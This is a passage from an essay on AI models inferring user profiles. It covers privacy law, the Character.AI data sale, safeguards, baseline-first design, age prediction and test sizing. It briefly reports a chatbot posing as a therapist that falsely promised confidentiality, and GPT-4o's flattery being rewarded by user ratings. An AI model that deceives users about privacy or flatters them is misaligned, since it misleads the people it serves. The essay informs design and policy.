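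People can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. But the right to deletion covers what a business collected *from* them, so a company could argue that it may keep its inferences after deleting the chats they came from. The act applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in personal data.

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law should close such gaps with a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered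 unreasonable.

An employer that wanted to reject applicants because a chatbot had classed them as "holistic" would struggle with all three. It would probably fail on reliability alone, because ordinary chats reveal little about personality. The proposal probably would not cover an assistant that used the same label only to choose between a diagram and a paragraph.

An inference about an identifiable person is normally personal data under the GDPR, so Zaman and Garimella go too far when they write that the regulation offers virtually no protection against inferences. But the right to correct data is hard to use against a prediction. Nobody can prove today that they will not lose interest in a course next month, in the way they could prove that a recorded date of birth is wrong. The Court of Justice has also been inconsistent about whether assessments of a person are personal data. It held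 in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, and in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script were.

Companies could object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, and that "reasonable" is too vague to plan around. A more serious difficulty is that proving accuracy takes data, so a company would have to collect many people's true sexual orientation before it could show that it infers the trait reliably. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first test partly addresses this, because a regulator could find the basis for even an accurate inference unacceptable. Accuracy should never be enough on its own, since a correct guess about an illness can do more harm than a wrong one.

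### From better help to advertising

A profile built for one purpose can be useful for others. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would begin using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms in most countries. It said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics for advertising. But conversations about other subjects can still point to sensitive traits. A request for breakfasts to eat before dawn, for example, may suggest that the user is fasting for Ramadan.

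Advertisers may be able to learn things from chats that they can't learn from older records. For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube records. The ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. A company that holds both kinds of data could combine them.

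Thinking styles also have a commercial use. CNET's banner advertisements already differed for impulsive and deliberative readers. An assistant could record that a user decides quickly so that it can give them shorter answers, and a seller could use the same record to offer them expensive extras at the checkout. A system can also infer traits wrongly. If it takes a female engineer for a man because she asks about Linux, it may show her different job advertisements from those it shows other women, and she may never learn why.

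### The sale of Character.AI

A company may also sell its profiles along with its business. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, brand and AI models. The bid was worth more than $32 million, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that the platform had 21 million accounts. The sale still needs a court's approval.

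The user data for sale with the service include chat logs, locations, IP addresses and risk scores, as Harrison Dupré reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026). The company inferred the risk scores, so the sale includes its inferences about users as well as their conversations. At least 2.1 million of the users are minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

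US bankruptcy law restricts a company's sale of personal data if its privacy policy promised not to transfer the data. Character.AI argues that its policy allows the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The states also wanted nine conditions on the use of the data. Rijo (2026) found none of them in the standard contract for bidders, as reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The court could still add conditions when it approves the sale.

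Few users will have read the policy, and the chatbot may have told some of them something quite different. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a test by consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data.

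### What each safeguard prevents

A designer can limit these risks in several ways, but no single safeguard covers them all:

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Theft, sale or later use of old notes | Inference before the deadline, or from chats the company keeps |
| Storage on the user's device | The company, or its buyer, holding the profile | Notes that the device sends to an online model; other people with access to the device |
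| Visible, editable profile | Errors that nobody notices | Correct but unwelcome inferences; anything missing from the display |
| Bar on reuse | Advertising and sales based on the profile | Theft, and companies that break the rule |

Deleting data quickly protects users against buyers better than any promise, because a company can't sell what it has deleted. The company has to delete the chats as well as its notes about the user. If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off, OpenAI keeps the past chats and may create new memories from them if the person turns memory on again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Keeping old notes can create another risk. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in assistants with persistent memory, in which users' past disclosures lead them to disclose more.

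Storing notes about a user on their device protects privacy best if the model runs there too. If a phone sends the relevant notes to a company's servers with each question, the company sees a few at a time and could reassemble them unless it deletes each request.

Of the four, only a visible profile, such as Chen and colleagues' dashboard, helps with the Nirvana problem. But a user who edits an entry still cannot control who else reads it.

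Barring reuse matters most for inferences that are harmless in one setting but damaging in another. Knowing that someone "needs things explained twice" helps a tutor, but it could lead an employer to reject or dismiss that person. A promise in a privacy policy offers weak protection because companies can rewrite their policies. A legal ban, or a contract that binds any future owner, is stronger.

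Designers can also store less by recording the interaction mode without the trait behind it. For the patient with back pain, a system could store "explain medical terms" instead of "no medical training, chronic back pain". The shorter note is enough for the assistant to give the explanations the patient needs, and an advertiser or a buyer would learn much less from it.

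## What a new user should see first, and how to test it

When the patient with back pain first messages an assistant, the assistant has only that message and no note telling it to explain medical terms. It can guess what the patient needs and adapt at once, or start with the unpersonalized baseline and adapt when it knows more.

### The case for starting with the baseline

A baseline answer gives the user something to compare adapted answers with. If the first answer the patient gets is already simplified, they can't tell that the assistant took them for a layperson and left out the anatomy. If the assistant gives the ordinary answer first and then offers a plainer one, the patient can see what it guessed about them and how that changes the answer, and can turn the offer down if the guess is wrong.

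Giving new users the same first answer to a question also makes their replies easier to interpret. Suppose everyone who asks about back pain gets the same answer, and three in ten write back to ask what a word means. Because they all read the same text, the differences in their replies come from the users, apart from chance. If the assistant had instead given a technical answer to everyone who used the word "lumbar", more of those users would have asked what a word meant, partly because the answer contained harder words.

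A designer can't always get this evidence later by turning personalization off. On X, switching the algorithm off did not seem to undo the effects of switching it on. Early adaptation can also make answers fit the user less well. In PrefDisco, asking a few questions and adapting produced a worse match than the generic answer in 29 per cent of the model-test pairings.

### What a baseline costs

This approach works badly for users the baseline doesn't suit. A patient who gets a page of anatomy may close the assistant before it can adapt. Waiting for several clicks before adapting, as BT and CNET did, has the same drawback.

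A baseline answer's length, vocabulary and assumptions also suit some people better than others, as Kantharuban and colleagues found with race. The generic answer may not suit the average user either. In Bose and colleagues' tests, answers based on the average person's preferences did far better than generic ones. The first answer should therefore be the best single version the designer can find, which may be quite different from what a model writes without instructions.

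Even a very good version will annoy some users if everyone sees the same one. Hauser and colleagues mention that Intel added a verbal adviser to its website to help people find software for their digital cameras, and successful downloads rose by 27 per cent. But the more analytic customers found the adviser annoying and wanted a list.

Users also tend to stay with the kind of answer they get first, much as most people in Yang's experiment sent the assistant's letter even though it was not what they had asked for. A user who gets long answers at first may assume the assistant always answers at length, and never find out that it can ask guiding questions.

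An answer that comes too soon can also replace the user's own thinking, and some participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues learned more without the AI's recommendation. This is a reason to ask students what they would try before showing them any answer, personalized or not, though asking doesn't help someone who just needs the result.

Some of this drawback is avoidable, because an assistant that starts with the baseline can still use what the user has said. If the patient writes "I have no medical training", the assistant can answer in plain language without inferring a profile. Waiting makes sense only when the assistant would be guessing about the user.

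### How often people change what they are given

In 2016, a few months after Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline, the company said that only 2 per cent of users had turned it off. Twitter took this as good news, but in *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline*, Statt asks how many people knew they were using it. In 2023, 24 per cent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X used the chronological feed.

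Users may leave a control unused even when they know about it. In a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, at most 31 per cent of users had ever used the settings that limit harmful or upsetting content on social media. Another 47 per cent knew about the settings but had never used them, and 22 per cent had not heard of them.

People respond very differently when asked directly. When Apple's option to refuse tracking by apps was deep in its privacy settings, 25 per cent of users found it and opted out, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2021). When Apple began to ask people directly, 84 per cent refused, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told Project Syndicate. The two figures may not describe the same users, and "tracking" sounds worse than "personalization", but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 59 percentage points.

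People may answer even a direct question just to make it go away. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined how people respond to cookie consent banners. When a banner had a "Reject All" button, 20 per cent clicked it. When an "X" in the corner also rejected all cookies, people clicked the "X", apparently to get rid of the banner as quickly as possible. A company would be wrong to count those clicks as considered refusals, or to count silence as consent.

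In a 2024 poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, majorities in all three countries wanted social media companies to stop profiling people's behaviour by default, RTÉ reports. This suggests the opposite of Twitter's 2 per cent figure, though a campaign group commissioned the poll and agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Still, so few people change their settings that a low rate of switching is poor evidence that they are happy with them.

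Most users will keep a wrong profile or an unsuitable baseline if the only way to change it is in a settings menu. An assistant that starts with the baseline therefore has to suggest the alternatives itself.

### Five ways to begin

| Design | What the new user does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline first | Reads an ordinary answer, then asks for changes | Errors are easy to see | Poor start for unusual users |
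| Two answers side by side | Reads both and picks one | Direct comparison | Twice the reading |
| Offered mode | Accepts or declines a suggestion | Little effort, and the guess is visible | Interrupts the user |
| Silent adaptation with a switch | Nothing, unless they notice a problem | No effort | Wrong guesses persist |
| Choice at sign-up | Picks a mode before trying any | Applies from the first answer | Users don't yet know what they need |

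Asking users to choose at sign-up works for facts they already know, such as which language they read or whether they eat meat, but it works badly for kinds of help they have never tried. Hauser and colleagues decided against testing shoppers' cognitive style on arrival because shoppers would find the test intrusive and might leave. They also doubted that letting visitors choose everything would work, since each added option makes a site more confusing.

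Showing two answers side by side provides a fair comparison if the system varies which one comes first. But T-POP needed about 20 such choices to learn much, and people choose what appeals to them at the time. At midnight, a student choosing between a finished solution and a set of questions will pick the solution. Side-by-side answers are best used occasionally, on tasks long enough to justify the extra reading.

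ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, offers a mode much like the one the student in the earlier example might get. When a teenager asks for a finished assignment, ChatGPT may suggest Study mode, which gives hints and asks questions. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests in which ChatGPT made this suggestion in response to 91 per cent of 80 homework requests. It still completed the assignment in all 80 cases, compared with about 80 per cent before the launch. The tests show that an offer can't protect a student who is determined to decline it, but they don't show how many real students would accept, because the testers were trying to get the work done.

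Study mode has a "Show me the answer" button, which appeared in 43 per cent of responses on a 13-year-old's account and 90 per cent on a 17-year-old's. Parents can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting the word "@study" from the message. That is sensible for a student with a deadline in 15 minutes, but it also means parents can't rely on the setting to keep a teenager in Study mode.

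The problem with switches affects silent adaptation most. A company that uses this design should at least put the switch next to the answer, as Gemini did with "Try without personalization". *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, from the Finnish fund Sitra, rates services on how easily users can turn personalization off. Pinterest got one out of five because the testers could find no real off switch. LinkedIn got five, partly because Sitra found that it lets people turn personalization off either temporarily or permanently. An assistant could offer the same two options, "just this once" and "from now on", and the user's selection would also determine how long the system keeps that preference.

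For most assistants, it is probably best to combine two of these designs by starting with a good baseline, then making a short offer when the system has a reasonable guess. The user doesn't have to configure anything, and the system doesn't act on a guess the user hasn't seen.

### When to adapt, ask or wait

How good a guess has to be depends on what it would gain and what a mistake would cost. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, the right adaptation raises a user's result by 8 points and the wrong one lowers it by 12. If the system is right with probability p, the average change is

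8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12

This is positive only if p is above 0.6, so the system should adapt only when it is more than 60 per cent confident. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. The same calculation gave the 77 per cent threshold for leaving out guidance in Kalyuga's geometry experiment.

The system can also ask, "Would you like this in plain language?" Suppose the time and irritation of being asked take away c points, and that the user answers correctly. Before that loss, people for whom the guess was right gain 8 points and the rest stay at the baseline, so the average change is 8p − c. Asking is better than keeping the baseline if p is above c/8, and better than adapting without asking if p is below 1 − c/12.

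| Cost of asking | Keep the baseline | Ask | Adapt without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 92% | Above 92% |
| 3 points | Below 37.5% | 37.5% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 4.8 points or more | Below 60% | Never | Above 60% |

A question that takes little effort to answer is worth asking even when the system is fairly confident in its guess about the user. If the answer will hold for 20 sessions, the effort per session is a twentieth as large, so asking is worthwhile in almost every case. But when the user is working at midnight before a deadline, the interruption may outweigh any benefit from the answer.

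The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. The detector that reported 80 per cent confidence was right about only 31 per cent of the people it flagged. The formula would predict an average gain of 4 points for the people flagged, but they would actually lose an average of 5.8 points.

A designer also has to measure the 8 and the 12. Until then, it is safer to assume that mistakes do a lot of harm, because a user who gets a bad first answer may not return.

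### Age prediction as a protective default

Sometimes one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other that the system should start with the cautious option until the user shows that it is wrong. ChatGPT's age prediction tries to do this. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer version when it is unsure or lacks information. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active and their usage over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about.

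If treating a minor as an adult does ten times as much harm as treating an adult as a minor, the teen version is the better choice whenever the probability that the user is under 18 exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports about 100 million under-18 users a week, and ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so roughly one user in ten is a minor. At that ratio of harms, a new user who has revealed nothing should start in the teen version. A stated adult age would lower the probability, perhaps to below 9 per cent, by an amount that depends on how often teenagers lie about their age.

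Minors can apparently lie to the system successfully. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. If that rate applied to all 100 million minors, the system would misclassify 12 million of them a week.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes about 1,000 messages that Common Sense Media's testers sent over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, then said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

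A system that looks at usage over time may need more than a week, and it might have caught these accounts later. But "I'm 13" is explicit, and the system should apply protective defaults without waiting weeks for behaviour to confirm it. At the 10-to-1 ratio above, the system should act on such statements even if nine in ten were jokes.

Mistakes also happen in the other direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults, including long-standing subscribers, were put in the teen version. They can correct this guess, which was made without asking them, by giving more personal data, either a selfie or an identity document, to an outside company called Persona. OpenAI says it never receives the image and that Persona deletes it within seven days, but some users said they would rather cancel.

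That is a real drawback, but a limited one, since the account keeps working and the system stops guessing once the user verifies their age. A bigger concern is that the cautious version may not be safer. Common Sense Media sent the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. For prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis help, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, according to Fowler, and the share referring the user to a specific professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. Either way, designers need to test the cautious version as carefully as the system that assigns people to it.

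Little of this justifies a protective default for thinking styles, because an answer with too many diagrams does no comparable harm. The closest case is prior knowledge in a risky subject. If a patient might miss a warning because it is in technical language, the assistant should explain the warning to everyone until it has good evidence that the reader is a clinician. A clinician who doesn't need the explanation loses only a few seconds reading it.

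### Laws that guarantee an unprofiled option

China and the European Union both give people a right to recommendations that don't depend on a profile. Article 17 of the Chinese rule, which took effect on 1 March 2022, requires providers to offer a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. A Chinese commentator translated by CSIS, a US research institute, found the new switch in the settings of Zhihu and Taobao. Douyin, Baidu and WeChat also added one, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). Zhang predicted that the option would make little difference to the companies because most people would not know about it or would not bother with it.

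China has since pushed platforms towards finer controls. Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* reports that in May 2025 Douyin began letting people see what they had recently viewed and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a shopping and social media app, added an "Explore More" button, which lets users request exploration.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that this also covers the selection of advertisements. Under Article 27(3), people must be able to choose and change the version at any time through a control that is "directly and easily accessible", wording that EDRi (2026) quotes from the law in a complaint against YouTube.

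The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom tested these articles in court by suing Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Instagram and Facebook did have an unprofiled feed, but Bits of Freedom (2025) said that Meta had hidden it behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened them. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember each user's choice. The court reasoned that having to choose repeatedly wears people out and undermines their autonomy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court considered this a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits.

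*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that Meta had told the court the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta made them in just over three months, on 6 January 2026, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then, Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal but planned to contest it in a full trial. In May, it asked the Dutch Supreme Court to review the case. The ruling is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands.

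The appeal court did not accept every complaint. It let Meta keep the small downward arrow beside "For You" because it thought users would recognize it as a menu. It also did nothing about the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to them.

Both laws are about recommendations, so they probably don't cover an assistant's choice between a short answer and guiding questions. Neither makes the unprofiled version the default. The Taipei Times reported that a policy under discussion in China in 2021 would have required apps to get consent before personalizing. The campaign group People vs Big Tech wants European platforms to start with profiling off. It is hard to say whether the existing rights change much. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to find out how often people switch to an unprofiled feed.

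The Dutch case also shows why the baseline in a test has to work as well as the personalized version in every other respect. If people who turn profiling off also lose their messages, many will turn it back on, and the company could mistake this for a preference for profiling.

### Designing the test

A designer who wants to know whether a profile helps should randomly assign new users to one of four groups and keep them there across sessions:

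| Group | What its members get |
|---|---|
| Random | A mode chosen by chance |
| Best single version | The mode that works best on average |
| User-chosen | The mode they pick from a short menu |
| Inferred | The mode their profile recommends |

The difference between the last group and the best single version is the value of the profile. CNET's test lacked this comparison. The difference between the inferred and user-chosen groups shows whether guessing works better than asking.

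The random group should start first, because its results show which single mode is best. With three modes, about a third of the group will get the mode their profile would have recommended, so the average result for that third gives an early estimate of how well inference would do. The team should then measure the winning mode again on new users, because a winner has usually had some good luck and its first score will be a little too high.

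The team should count everyone in the group they started in, including those who skip the menu or leave after one answer. People who choose guiding questions are probably keener students than people who choose quick answers, so the team would learn little about the modes by comparing the two within the user-chosen group. If the team dropped those who left, a mode that drove away struggling students would seem to improve the results.

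The test should measure outcomes that match the user's purpose, including some that can only be measured later. For students, this could be a test taken without help a week later. For patients, it could be whether they remember which warning signs mean they should see a doctor. Ratings given right after an answer are worth collecting, but they can reward flattery, as happened with GPT-4o. The team should also count corrections and returning users.

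After the trial, the company should keep part of the best-single-version group unpersonalized for a year or more. Comparing other users with this group would show whether later changes in users come from the profile, rather than from using an assistant or from model upgrades. Members of the group should still be able to give the assistant instructions and to leave the group.

### How many users it takes

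For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a sale or a correct answer, a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference between the groups. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80 per cent power), and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none (5 per cent significance). A more exact multiplier is 15.7, so the rule slightly overestimates. Applied to the scores from the BT simulation, it gives:

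| Comparison | Scores | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random version and best single version | 0.3205 and 0.3625 | 2,000 |
| Best single version and matched, planned site | 0.3625 and 0.3844 | 7,800 |
| Best single version and matched, existing site | 0.3625 and 0.3646 | 840,000 |

Halving the difference a test has to detect quadruples the number of users it needs. A site with 100,000 visitors a year could make the second comparison in eight weeks, but the third would take almost 17 years, and the broadband on sale would have changed by then. The comparison that found most of BT's gain also needs the fewest users.

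Dropout and multiple comparisons both increase the number of users a test needs. If only four in ten users return for a delayed test, a group has to start with 19,500 people to end with 7,800. If a team makes four comparisons at 5 per cent significance, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as about 19 per cent. Using a 1.25 per cent threshold for each comparison keeps that chance to 5 per cent at most, but requires about 42 per cent more users.

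The test needs fewer people if it compares only those who would see a different version because of the profile. Suppose the profile recommends the best single version for four users in five. Those users get the same thing in both groups and add only noise. The system can work out a recommendation for everyone before the groups see anything different, then leave those users out of the comparison. The whole gain comes from the remaining fifth, so the average gain is five times as large among them. The test then needs a fifth as many people overall, about 1,600 per group for the planned site and 168,000 for the existing one.

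Test scores often need fewer people than yes-or-no outcomes. If d is the difference in standard deviations, the rule becomes 16/d² people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.32, the average that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found for matching, takes about 160. Detecting an effect of 0.04, from the review of 17 meta-analyses, takes 10,000.

*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, a registered experiment, plans for 400 users per group, which should be enough to detect a difference of 9.9 percentage points in how many people turn personalization off. A study of this ordinary size could detect a change like the one Apple saw when it began asking users for permission, but it would almost certainly miss a gain of two points.

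A team should therefore decide before the test how large a gain would justify keeping a profile. BT might have cared about a 0.6 per cent rise in sales. A user would hardly notice an improvement of that size in an assistant's answers, and would still have a profile that someone could steal, sell or misread. A team with only a few thousand users can use them to find the best single version and to test a short offer of other modes. It can leave inference until it has enough users to test whether it helps.
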